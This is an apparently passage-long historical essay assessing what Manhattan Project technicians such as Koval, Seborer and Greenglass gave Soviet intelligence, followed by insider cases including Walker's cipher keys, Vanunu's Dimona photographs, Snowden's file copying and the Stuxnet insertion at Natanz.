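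The wartime records contradict this. According to the Dayton history, Los Alamos developed and made the initiators, using polonium from Dayton. Los Alamos moved production to a new laboratory of its own in September 1945. Planning to transfer the work to Dayton began during 1946, and the transfer was almost complete at the end of that year, long after Koval had gone. Schoke remembered Dayton combining polonium with beryllium to make triggers, and Monsanto's chemists were preparing neutron sources there in 1944 and 1945, so Koval could have seen related experiments. But his job would have taught him how to make the polonium, not how to build the initiator. A report on polonium manufacture, like the one of February 1946, fits that job much better than a recipe for an initiator does.

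Koval told Kramish in 2003 that he had received no high awards on his return. The Soviet army discharged him in 1949 as a private and an untrained rifleman, and the best job the GRU could get him was as a laboratory assistant at his old institute. He blamed the official anti-Semitism of the time and suspicion of his American background. His treatment is therefore weak evidence that his reports were unimportant, and a medal awarded 58 years after the bomb test is not much better evidence that they were vital.

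### Seborer and the firing circuit

Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified Oscar Seborer as a Los Alamos spy from FBI files about an informant in the American Communist Party. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) recounts how Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, confided in the informant in 1955. Needleman wrote down Seborer's name, added "He handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper.

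Vassiliev's notes from the KGB archive support the identification. They include a 1947 message about an agent called Godsend, who had been at Los Alamos and was one of three brothers in a group that someone at Amtorg had organized. Moscow wanted to know whether he could go back. Seborer, whose brothers Max and Stuart fit the other two brothers' cover names, applied for a civilian job at Los Alamos on 28 May 1947 and withdrew the application a month later.

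Seborer started at Los Alamos on 21 December 1944, in a section of the Explosives Division under Lewis Fussell that built electronics for measuring test explosions and setting off detonators. In March 1945 the section became a separate group called X-5, or Detonating Circuit. The bomb had 32 detonators, each with two firing cables in case one failed, and the circuit had to send a strong electrical pulse down all 64 cables at almost the same instant. X-5 was responsible for only one part of the firing system. Another division developed the detonators, with the physicist Luis Alvarez supervising the work.

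On 9 April the laboratory lent Seborer to a group under John Manley that was preparing to measure the first bomb test, code-named Trinity. The group rehearsed on 7 May by setting off 100 tons of ordinary explosive in the desert, and Carr sees no reason to doubt that Seborer watched. Fussell got him back a week later, but Seborer soon returned to the test site to work on experiments that measured how the explosion shook the ground.

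While on loan, the technician saw work outside his own narrow job. He might have seen much more if he had been transferred to the Destination Program, which was preparing the bombs for use against Japan. His name was on a list for the program in March, but Carr and McGehee found that it was gone by June. After the war his group moved into Z Division, which took over many of the program's tasks, including assembling and stockpiling weapons. He worked there as an electrical technician until the Army discharged him early in 1946.

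### The dispute over Seborer

William Broad argued in the New York Times on 27 January 2020 that Seborer might have been one of the most damaging spies in history. In the article, *Fourth Spy at Los Alamos Knew a Bomb's Inner Secrets* (available on RallyPoint), Broad wrote that Seborer's knowledge "most likely surpassed" that of the other three Los Alamos spies and played a crucial part in how quickly the Soviets copied the bomb. He reasoned that the others had given the Soviets an overview, while Seborer knew the firing circuits firsthand. Klehr told Broad, "We had no idea he was that important."

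Carr answered first in the article on Seborer he wrote that April and then in the laboratory's own magazine. In the magazine article, *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*, Carr (2020) accepted that Seborer probably knew a considerable amount about the firing circuit, and something about measuring equipment and how the bomb went together. But he objected to the comparison. He argued that Seborer knew nothing about making plutonium or enriching uranium and little if anything about the physics of the weapon, so he had access to "only a very small fraction" of the bomb's secrets. Carr put him roughly level with Greenglass and far below Fuchs.

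In September 1956 the FBI was trying to determine how much Seborer could have given away. Donald Dickason, a security official at the Atomic Energy Commission, sent some of the FBI's statements to Los Alamos for checking. Ralph Carlisle Smith, who had helped write the laboratory's official history, replied the next day. He complained that he had seen only fragments of the FBI's report. He did not remember Seborer and did not know whether Seborer had had access to the information.

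Smith confirmed that Seborer was a military technician in both the Explosives Division and Z Division. He also agreed with part of the FBI's suggestion that Seborer could have worked out the mechanics of the bomb. He thought someone with even a limited knowledge of nuclear physics could deduce from the information in Z Division that implosion squeezed the core until it became supercritical. A person could know this basic idea and still be unable to design a lens or say how far the core had to be compressed, so it falls well short of what the Times called "an intimate understanding of the bomb's inner workings".

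The FBI had also asked whether safes were left open during working hours so that classified papers were readily available. Smith confirmed that policy allowed this if an authorized person was watching. Seborer was presumably authorized to use the records he needed in his own group, so the rule would not have stopped him from studying everything about the firing circuit. But to read another group's papers, he would have had to evade whoever was watching or find the papers unattended. Patrols collected about thirty forgotten documents a week, so people did not always follow the rules.

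Carr infers largely from the rules that Seborer probably could not have obtained important design records from other divisions. The rules are a reasonable guide to what Seborer was allowed to see, but Schoke's experience in the instrument group shows that practice could differ from policy. Carr's case is stronger where it relies on memos recording Seborer's groups, dates and duties. None of these memos places him near the plutonium chemistry or the theoretical work.

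The best evidence the Times offers is a Soviet diagram of June 1946 that shows pairs of wires running from an electrical controller to the detonators, with some labels in English first and Russian second. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who analyzed it, told the Times that it clearly came from spying and that he did not know whether any of the other known spies had access to such material. He said Seborer's information "could have been unique", but that did not mean it was. Drawing such a diagram takes much less than a technician's knowledge of the circuit, and Fuchs, who attended meetings across the divisions, could plausibly have described that much.

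What Seborer delivered is even harder to establish, because the 1956 letters deal only with what he could have seen. The KGB's 1947 message described his group as having "hardly been used for work", which is hard to reconcile with Needleman's boast about a formula. Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have spied for the GRU before the KGB took the group over in 1945. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Seborer was working there at the time, as was Koval from August, and either could have been the source. The Soviet government gave Seborer the Order of the Red Star in 1964. Klehr and Haynes take this as a sign that he had contributed something important, but Carr points out that the decoration was fairly common.

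Carr is closer to the truth on the main question. Seborer may well have known more than any other spy about how to fire the detonators, and the Times could have defended that narrower claim. But neither side has produced evidence that he knew more about the bomb as a whole, or that the Soviets built theirs faster because of him.

### Narrow and wide access

Seborer's job gave him detailed knowledge of a narrow area. A technician who has spent months building and testing a circuit can explain how it works, what went wrong with earlier versions and how close together the pulses have to be. That could save another country's engineers a good deal of time if the circuit was what they were missing. They would learn very little from him about the parts that came from other divisions.

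As a safety officer, Koval could learn a little about many stages of the work, including where material came from, how much there was, where it was going and roughly what people did to it on the way. He could learn all this without knowing how to repair the counter he used for his checks. Such facts are most useful to an intelligence service that can combine them with information it already has. They are also more useful when the person collecting them understands what they mean, and Koval was a graduate chemist, though his job title did not suggest it.

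Compartmentalization works fairly well against someone like Seborer. It limits the loss to one component and whatever the technician picks up on loan, and it lets investigators estimate that loss afterward. Carr used a handful of memos about Seborer's groups to list, 75 years later, what he probably knew. No such list can be made for Koval, because his work required him to enter areas closed to other people. The FBI ended up with more than a thousand pages on him and no conclusion about what he had taken.

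Seborer later had a job with wide access himself. After a master's degree in electrical engineering, he worked on sonar at a Navy laboratory in Connecticut. The commanding officer tried to remove him as a security risk in 1949, but a review board overturned the decision. In 1950 he transferred to the Navy's Bureau of Ships in Washington, where he helped plan the installation of electronic equipment in American and European harbors. The equipment was unclassified, but its locations were secret, and someone planning the installations would have needed to know them. Seborer was the only man in the unit without a security clearance. He resigned on 1 June 1951 and sailed for Europe a month later. Klehr and Haynes do not know what, if anything, he gave the Soviets from either Navy job.

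## What the workers' information was worth to the Soviet bomb program

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Spies could speed up the Soviet program in three ways. They could supply new facts, such as the dimensions of a part. They could confirm facts that Soviet scientists already had from another source, which made it safer to act on them. And they could pass on practical workshop know-how, such as how to cast a large block of explosive without bubbles. Greenglass, Seborer and Koval worked among people with that know-how, but they seem to have sent mostly facts, and two physicists at Los Alamos were sending more and better ones.

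### New facts

Klaus Fuchs knew both how to make the material for a bomb and how to design one, a combination Carr considers almost unique among the project's senior researchers. Before he reached Los Alamos, he advised Kellex, the company designing a plant at Oak Ridge to enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through fine barriers. He said he worked out the theory of the plant's control system.

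His most valuable news from Los Alamos may have concerned plutonium. The simplest kind of atomic bomb is a gun that fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In the spring of 1944, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope, plutonium-240, that gives off far more neutrons than anyone had expected. In a gun, those neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun that July and turned to implosion, which brings the metal together much faster. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so they could not have found this out at the time. Holloway calls the information "totally new to them" in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

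In June 1945 Fuchs gave Harry Gold a detailed description of the implosion bomb and a sketch with measurements, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Gold collected Greenglass's lens sketch on the same trip. If that sketch resembled the one Greenglass redrew for the jury, it had no dimensions.

Theodore Hall, the other physicist, had graduated from Harvard at eighteen and was a junior scientist on the plutonium bomb. John Earl Haynes, interviewed in 2017 for Voices of the Manhattan Project, says that Hall sought out Soviet intelligence while on leave in the autumn of 1944, a few weeks before Rosenberg recruited Ruth Greenglass. A college roommate made the first trip to New Mexico to collect his material. Hall's material is less well documented than Fuchs's, but Moscow already had a physicist inside the plutonium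 work when Greenglass agreed to help.

Greenglass may still have provided some new information at first. Soviet intelligence lost track of Fuchs for several months when he moved to Los Alamos, so the lens sketch of January 1945 may have reached New York when Moscow's only other account was Hall's. The sketch could show that the Americans were shaping explosives to squeeze something evenly, but Greenglass could not have explained that stray neutrons had forced them to use this method. Six months later, Fuchs had described the whole bomb.

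Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told The Independent that a cross-section of the American prototype had been particularly helpful. He almost certainly meant Fuchs's, not the one Greenglass drew in September 1945. By MacKenzie's account, the documents that Khariton and a few trusted colleagues received in the second half of that year came from Fuchs, and Philip Morrison called Greenglass's drawing a caricature.

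Koval and Seborer had a better chance of sending something that the physicists had not. Fuchs had worked on the design of the initiator, but he had no obvious reason to know how the Dayton plant extracted its polonium. If Koval's report, which Russian sources date to February 1946, described that process, it is the most likely source of new information from any of the three workers. Seborer could have described the firing circuit in more detail than a theorist, though nobody knows whether he did.

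### Confirming what others had said

Soviet leaders needed confirmation because they distrusted their own spies. In the autumn of 1941, Moscow received the MAUD report from John Cairncross, the private secretary of a British minister. The report, a British government study, concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. Moscow did nothing with it at first, partly because the German army was approaching the city. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, also thought the atomic reports were probably a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end.

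News of German work on a bomb then arrived by a separate route, and in September 1942 Stalin signed an order to set up a small project. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead the project, read the British MAUD report that autumn and judged that very good physicists had written it. The Soviet Union had needed both a second source of information and a competent reader before it acted on the report.

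A source can confirm something without understanding it. Late in 1941 a Communist doctor in New York told the KGB some gossip from a Columbia University physicist that Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, was about to visit London to discuss an explosive of enormous power. Haynes says that neither the doctor nor the KGB's New York office knew what this was about, but Cairncross confirmed from London that Urey was coming. A few months later Moscow made the uranium bomb a priority for its American spies.

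Beria took charge of the atomic project at the end of 1944 and stayed suspicious of it. When a scientist showed him some plutonium and pointed out that it was warm, Beria said someone could have heated it. Minutes after the 1949 test, he drove out to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether the two explosions had looked alike.

A simple calculation shows how much a second or third spy is worth to someone like this. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a bomb design is genuine and that the Americans have planted it. An agent then sends a report that matches the design. Such a report has an 80 percent chance of turning up if the design is genuine and a 20 percent chance if it is a plant, so it is four times likelier in the first case. The rule for updating is

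new odds = old odds × 4.

The odds rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A second report of the same quality, from an agent with no connection to the first, raises them to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. A third raises them to 64 to 1, or 98 percent.

Greenglass was the third source on the plutonium bomb after Fuchs and Hall, and for this official he would add only about four points. He would be worth far more to someone who started out with a low opinion of the design:

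| Belief before any report | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 80 percent | 94 percent | 98 percent |
| 10 percent | 31 percent | 64 percent | 88 percent |

The official in the bottom row gains 24 points from the third source. Beria may have been more like that official in 1945, which is the best argument that a machinist's sketches mattered.

The gain shrinks if the sources are connected, because a fake that fooled one would probably fool the other. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the second agent is only repeating the first. The second report will then match the first 90 percent of the time if the design is genuine (half the time automatically, and in 80 percent of the remaining cases) and 60 percent of the time if it is fake. A match is therefore only 1.5 times as likely with a genuine design as with a fake, so it raises the odds that the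 design is genuine from 4:1 to 6:1, or 86 percent. If the second agent always repeats the first, the official's confidence stays at 80 percent.

Haynes calls the mix of a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a practical machinist at Los Alamos "a perfect combination" for Moscow, because they saw the same project from different positions and could expose one another's exaggerations. American counterintelligence would also have had trouble coaching three very different people to tell a consistent false story. But the spies' reports were not fully independent. Gold collected papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass in June 1945, so if the FBI had been controlling him, it could have altered both sets.

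All three men also worked at the same laboratory, so they would have passed on its mistakes. Shortly before the first American test, Beria received a summary of several agents' reports that gave the date as 10 July and the expected yield as 5 kilotons. The test took place on 16 July and released at least four times as much energy. The agents seem to have accurately reported Los Alamos's own mistaken expectations.

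A machinist could confirm only the parts he had seen, and confirming the design of a lens revealed little about the plutonium inside it. Soviet scientists could also eventually check the information much better than any agent could, by running their own tests. Khariton said that they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments despite having Fuchs's information. Greenglass's reports of June and September 1945 would therefore have been most useful in the months when Khariton and Kurchatov were deciding whether to set aside their own design and copy the American one. Khariton told Holloway that they copied it because they were under pressure to build the bomb quickly, so he may not have needed Greenglass's reports to persuade him.

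### Workshop know-how

In 1943 Boris Podolsky, a theoretical physicist who had written a famous paper with Einstein, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to help. The KGB met him several times and lost interest. By Haynes's account, the KGB thought the Soviet Union had plenty of good theorists and needed people who were turning theory into a working bomb, but Podolsky would not join the Manhattan Project.

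MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that practical work was so hard to steal because building nuclear weapons depends on a good deal of tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and perhaps cannot. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can be written down and copied. The usual example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, which children learn by trying and falling off, not from a list of instructions.

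Part of their evidence is how badly the physicists underestimated the job. The first plan for Los Alamos, drawn up in 1942, provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and much of their work was on engineering problems that had seemed simple beforehand.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. They report that machinists' skill was crucial because no real part is a perfect sphere, and that computer-controlled tools had not entirely removed the need for it. A veteran of the early bombs said that the circuits' designers "almost had to be there" for assembly, since only they understood how the circuits worked. For one type of metal bond, workers were better than any instrument at spotting when the surface turned from shiny to slightly hazy.

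The Soviet program had Fuchs's diagram and description but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos. Khariton was asked why he needed as many as 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that number. His scientists had trouble casting large, uniform pieces of explosive and getting the detonators to fire together. In 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer had to take over the engineering, and another senior engineer took on the firing system. Greenglass and Seborer had worked in these areas.

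Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs. They wrote out a manual from memory, but Britain still took five years to build a bomb. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their explosive lenses shrank unevenly in the molds, and the builders filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

This evidence has weaknesses, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit most of them. Many of the designers they interviewed were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time, which gave them a reason to stress judgment that only testing could teach. Every foreign program also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in a CIA journal, Dennis reaches a moderate version of the same conclusion.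 He argues that a country without the tacit knowledge will fail more often, spend more and take longer, but can still succeed.

If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a machinist's skill is worth more to a rival, and his drawings less, than a physicist would suppose. To pass on the skill, he would have to work in the rival's shop. Greenglass, who was rated only semi-skilled, never did so and handed over drawings and written notes instead. He could have described some workshop knowledge, such as which molds the scientists had tried and abandoned, and this might have saved Soviet engineers a few failures. Their trouble with castings suggests he didn't tell them enough to make much difference, although they might have struggled more without him.

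Koval returned to the Soviet Union in 1948, before its first bomb test, but got only a job as a laboratory assistant. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that no member of the Manhattan Project ever joined the Soviet bomb effort. The Soviet government either did not see the value of Koval's experience or distrusted him too much to use it.

### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program fall between one and three years. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated in a November 1950 interview that Fuchs alone had saved one to two years, as reported in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together. Khariton told The Independent that the stolen plans had brought the test forward by two or three years. A summary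 of Holloway's research by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives a more cautious estimate of months or even years.

Khariton's figure deserves the most weight because he knew the work from the inside and had good reason to play down the spies' contribution. In 1993 he and Smirnov wrote *The Khariton version* to refute the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, had produced the bomb. Yet Khariton also wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs, and suggested a medal for him. He did not mention any of the technicians in that tribute.

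American forecasts are a poorer guide because the analysts had very little evidence. In October 1946 US intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to a CIA history. The bomb came in August 1949, between four months and four years earlier than forecast, but some of that gap is the analysts' error. Kurchatov's first target was 1947, so by his schedule the bomb was two years late.

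Khariton's scientists could save two or three years even though, as he said, they had to repeat all the American experiments, because they had fewer things to try. Fuchs's information gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once, and so did the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that the US government had published in August 1945. Part of the saving therefore came from a public book. Haynes's claim that espionage let the Soviets build the bomb in a fraction of the time the Americans had needed is too strong, since they took four years after receiving Fuchs's documents, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project itself.

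For much of those four years the Soviets were short of uranium and plutonium. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get uranium. Khariton and a colleague had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town that spring, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Large deposits were found in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them searching for or mining uranium. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and by the Nuclear Museum's account it was not running satisfactorily until the fall of 1948.

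This limits what any design secret could have been worth. The Soviets could not test a bomb until they had both a working design and enough plutonium. Finishing the design a few months earlier would have brought the test forward by those months if the plutonium was ready first, and not at all if the design was. The published histories do not settle which was ready first, but the trouble with the reactor makes it quite likely that the design was. Holloway adds that if the Soviets had enriched uranium sooner, their first bomb would have been the gun type. That type has no explosive lenses, so Greenglass's sketches would have been useless for it.

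Very little of the Soviet success in 1949 can be credited to the low-ranking workers. Carr rates Greenglass and Seborer about equally and calls Seborer's information "merely supplemental" compared with Fuchs's. The technicians' reports may have saved the program a few months at most, if they removed some doubt in 1945 or spared the engineers some failed castings, and they may have saved no time at all. Koval's contribution is the least certain, because Fuchs and Hall could not easily observe polonium production and the GRU's files on Koval remain mostly closed.

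That low value depended on Moscow also having information from the two physicists. If the Army had kept Fuchs and Hall out of Los Alamos, Greenglass's drawings might have been the best evidence Moscow had in 1945 that the Americans were building an implosion bomb. Soviet scientists would then have had to work out for themselves why the Americans needed one, and calculate every dimension.

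## Workers who supplied access instead of knowledge

Greenglass and Koval mostly told the Soviets about things they had seen. A spy who describes a secret can pass on only what he noticed, remembered and understood, and the recipient has to work out the rest. Rosenberg gave the Soviets an actual proximity fuze, so their engineers could learn more from it than he knew.

In later decades, other workers supplied things whose value depended very little on their own understanding. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union the keys to Navy ciphers. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at an Israeli nuclear plant, and Edward Snowden, a contractor who ran computer systems for the NSA, copied secrets and gave them to the press, not to a foreign intelligence service. Walker pleaded guilty and an Israeli court convicted Vanunu, but no court has tested the evidence against Snowden.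 According to newspaper reports, Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer, helped bring sabotage software into an Iranian plant.

### Walker and the cipher keys

A cipher machine scrambles a message according to its settings, which are called the key. A second machine of the same type, set to the same key, turns the scrambled text back into the message. In symbols, the sender transmits

*C* = *E*(*K*, *M*),

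where *M* is the message, *K* is the key and *E* is the scrambling that the machine performs. A receiver with the same machine and the same *K* can recover *M* from *C*. Designers assume that an enemy may capture a machine, so they make the possible keys too numerous to try one by one, and users change the key often. The secrecy of the whole network then depends on the people who hold the keys, and every ship and headquarters needed a radioman who held them.

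Walker qualified to maintain cipher equipment in 1963 and later ran the radio room of a missile submarine. By October 1967 he was a watch officer at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and short of money. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he photocopied a document at work, drove to Washington the next day and walked into the Soviet embassy. His papers included the following month's key list for an older machine, the KL-47. The KGB already had some NSA papers from another spy, and its officers could tell from the markings and format that the list was genuine. An internal NSA history published by the National Archives dates his first contact to January 1968, but Walker and two of the KGB officers involved gave October 1967.

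In early January 1968 Walker delivered a key list for the KW-7, the machine that carried much of the Navy's traffic. Later that month North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a working KW-7 aboard. According to the National Archives history, there is no direct evidence that the machine reached the Soviet Union, but ample indirect evidence that it went to a research center south of Moscow. American commanders knew they had lost the machine but kept using the KW-7 because, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Decade of the Spy* explains, they assumed that the Soviets could not read the messages without the key lists. The Soviets did need the lists, which Walker was already selling to them.

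John Walker mostly sold the Soviets expired keys. The person responsible for an old key card had 72 hours to destroy it, and Walker copied the cards first. Old keys were still useful because the Soviets had recorded the enciphered radio traffic and could decipher it later. Copying also left nothing for an inspector to find, because the original card was still there to be counted and destroyed. Laura Heath, an Army major, concluded in a 2001 thesis on the Navy's fleet broadcast system that its audits could not have detected illicit copying even in theory. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reproduces the thesis abstract.

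Keys also took up much less space than the messages they decrypted. Hundreds of messages crossed Walker's desk during a watch. He estimated that photographing twenty of them each time would have used more than a hundred rolls of film in six months, and in the early years everything he left for the KGB had to fit inside a soda can. The key list he took to the embassy covered a month of settings. With the right machine and recordings of the encrypted messages, Soviet analysts could use such a list to read messages Walker had never seen.

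Walker understood cipher machines well, but his spying barely required it. To copy a key card, he had to know which card mattered and when he would be alone with it. The KL-47 scrambled letters with rotors, which are wheels with wiring inside them, and the KGB gave Walker an electronic device that could read the wiring. The KGB also told him not to bother with maintenance manuals.

His partner, Jerry Whitworth, may have known even less about the operation. Walker recruited Whitworth, another Navy radioman, in the mid-1970s, and Whitworth kept supplying material after Walker retired from the Navy in 1976. At his trial, Whitworth said he had believed the information was going to American allies. The Soviets could use the keys whether or not that was true. *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a jury convicted him, that an appeals court upheld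 the verdict, and that he was paid $332,000. Walker's son Michael, a clerk on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, copied more than 1,500 documents for his father, including plans and details of weapons as well as the ship's newspaper.

The ring operated until the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985. The number of messages the Soviets read is uncertain. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected that summer, said that Walker's information had allowed the KGB to decipher more than a million, and that thousands of people had worked on them. NSA never confirmed this. In 1994 a Russian source who said he had headed the work told the Americans that he had only 25 people and that daily production was low. The two accounts may be somewhat closer than they sound, since 25 people working 250 days a year for 17 years could have reached a million by processing about nine messages each per day. But the Russian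 source did not describe even that much output.

Soviet analysts could have read some of the Navy's messages without Walker's keys. NSA found that the KW-7 became vulnerable to codebreakers if the Navy sent too much traffic over one network, and the Navy routinely sent six times the safe amount.

In *Ultra and the Walker Case* (1997), Captain Esmond Smith of the US Navy judged that many messages were months old by the time the Soviets deciphered them, so they were of questionable use in planning a particular operation. He thought the worst damage came from what the Soviet Navy learned about its own weaknesses and the weapons the Americans were developing next. Boris Solomatin, the KGB station chief who had accepted Walker's offer, valued the material both as a continuing supply of intelligence and for what it taught the Soviets over time about how the American military thought. Oleg Kalugin,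 Walker's first manager at the KGB, said that North Vietnam had also benefited, but Solomatin, who helped decide what Moscow shared with Hanoi, said the North Vietnamese had received very little. He had good reason to withhold the material, because using it too freely could have exposed the source.

The National Archives history calls Walker's operation almost certainly the most lucrative the Soviets ever ran. That is easy to accept even at the lower estimates, because Soviet analysts could read some secret American messages for about 17 years while the Americans kept sending them. From the early 1970s, the naval intelligence analyst Richard Haver saw signs that the Soviets knew things they should not have, but he had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk. In 1988, NSA decided to put more emphasis on two-person control of keys.

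### Vanunu's photographs

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Dimona, the nuclear center in Israel's Negev desert, from November 1976 to October 1985. Israel did not admit to having nuclear weapons. Vanunu worked partly in Machon 2, an underground plant where workers extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. In September 1985 he smuggled in a camera and took about sixty photographs on two consecutive nights. He left Israel in January 1986 with the pictures and his notes on how the plant operated.

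Peter Hounam, a reporter for the *Sunday Times* of London, flew to Australia to meet Vanunu. Hounam recalls in Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* that Vanunu was candid about what he knew and what he, as a technician, did not know. Hounam and his colleagues questioned him for nearly five weeks in Sydney and London, and showed the photographs to nuclear scientists.

The scientists could see more in the material than Vanunu could have explained. Theodore Taylor, a former American weapon designer, studied the photographs and a transcript of Vanunu's evidence for The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986). He concluded that Israel had been a full nuclear power for at least a decade. He also thought the evidence was consistent with Israel being able to build ten weapons a year, which would be smaller, lighter and more efficient than the first types built by the major powers. Vanunu only had to photograph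 the equipment, which included mock-ups of bomb components.

His notes were useful for the same reason. He recorded how much liquid flowed through each unit of the plant and how much plutonium it contained. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, used these figures 35 years later to calculate annual production. They assumed that the plant ran around the clock for 242 days a year, with a four-month break for maintenance:

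0.175 grams per liter × 20.9 liters per hour × 24 hours × 242 days ≈ 21.2 kilograms.

The *Sunday Times* had reported 40 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs at four kilograms each. The recalculated figure would be enough for about five. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin trace the larger estimate partly to Vanunu's account of how many plutonium "buttons", or small pieces of metal, the plant made each week. They suggest that some of the buttons may have come from older plutonium that Israel was recycling into new weapons, and that Vanunu did not know this. His count could be correct, but the estimate was too high because people treated every button as new production.

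Another detail in his notes helped explain how the reactor could have produced so much. American inspectors in 1961 had recorded uranium fuel rods 3.56 centimeters across, but Vanunu gave the diameter as two inches, or about five centimeters. Rods of that width hold almost exactly twice as much uranium at the same length. To produce that much, the reactor would also have had to run at about twice its original power, which Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin could not confirm from public information.

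Vanunu could not have copied some important information because he never had access to it. A 2004 petition from an Israeli civil rights group, reported by the left-wing World Socialist Web Site (2004), pointed out that he knew only the areas where he had worked. Thomas Cochran, an American nuclear weapons researcher, said that Vanunu never had information about where Israel deployed its weapons.

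Israeli agents seized Vanunu in Rome on 30 September 1986, five days before the newspaper published his story, and took him to Israel. A court tried him behind closed doors and sentenced him to 18 years. He had not sold anything to a foreign power, although publication made his information available to all of them. The authenticity of his disclosures is not in serious doubt, but the secrecy of the trial makes it hard to judge what harm the prosecution proved. Hounam, who testified for the defense, said that the disclosures had not weakened Israel militarily and had arguably strengthened it. He was not neutral, but his argument is plausible, since knowing that a country has a large arsenal may discourage attacks on it.

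### Snowden's files

Edward Snowden took a job as a systems administrator for the NSA in Hawaii in 2012. He began downloading files from the agency's networks shortly after he arrived, according to Morning Consult's *Declassified Snowden Report Says Stolen Documents Endangered Americans* (2016). In March 2013 he moved to another contracting job, with Booz Allen Hamilton, where he analyzed foreign networks and had access to more documents. Two months later he went on unpaid leave and flew to Hong Kong. He gave documents to journalists, who used them to reveal, among other things, that the government was collecting records of millions of phone calls.

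The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates that Snowden took 1.5 million classified documents. Reading them at one a minute would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work, and he had about a year. The number of useful documents is probably lower, since emptywheel's *Working Thread, HPSCI's Full Unbelievably Shitty Snowden Report* (2016) notes that a fifth were blank, but he still could not have read more than a small part of what he took.

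Snowden had to understand the computers that held the files. Systems administrators keep machines running and manage other people's access to them, so they often have permission to open or move files that they have no reason to read. Snowden probably needed his experience as an engineer to copy on such a scale. That experience didn't help him understand a report on a foreign weapon, for example, but he could take the report without understanding it. Copying model weights from an AI company would be similar, because the thief would need to know where the file was stored and how to move it, but not how the model worked.

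The House Intelligence Committee also accused Snowden of misleading colleagues to get their security credentials and of searching their personal drives. If that is true, those colleagues gave him access without knowing what he would use it for. The committee is not an ideal source, though. The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* disputes most of the committee's examples of Snowden's dishonesty, such as the accusation that he stole the answers to an entry test. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is "Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods"* (2016) relays his own dismissal of the report. Some of the committee's earlier claims about his education and injuries were also missing from the full version of its report.

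Nobody disputes that he took a very large number of documents and gave some to journalists, but the harm is disputed. The Justice Department charged him with espionage and theft, but the committee's public summary gave no examples of actual damage (BloombergQuint, 2016). The committee said that most of the files concerned defense secrets and had nothing to do with privacy. If so, the potential harm was much greater than the published stories suggest, but it depended on whether anyone else obtained the rest.

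### A water pump at Natanz

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. A computer virus called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the plant's control systems. For more than a decade, nobody outside the operation could say how it got in.

Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* describes two reports on how the virus got into the plant. In 2019 a Dutch and an American journalist reported that it came in through a mechanic at a front company, whom they believed to be Iranian and who was secretly working for the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* named him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai for a company that serviced Iran's oil and gas industry. The reports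 agree that he had a technical reason to be at the plant, but they differ on his nationality, which casts doubt on the quality of their sources.

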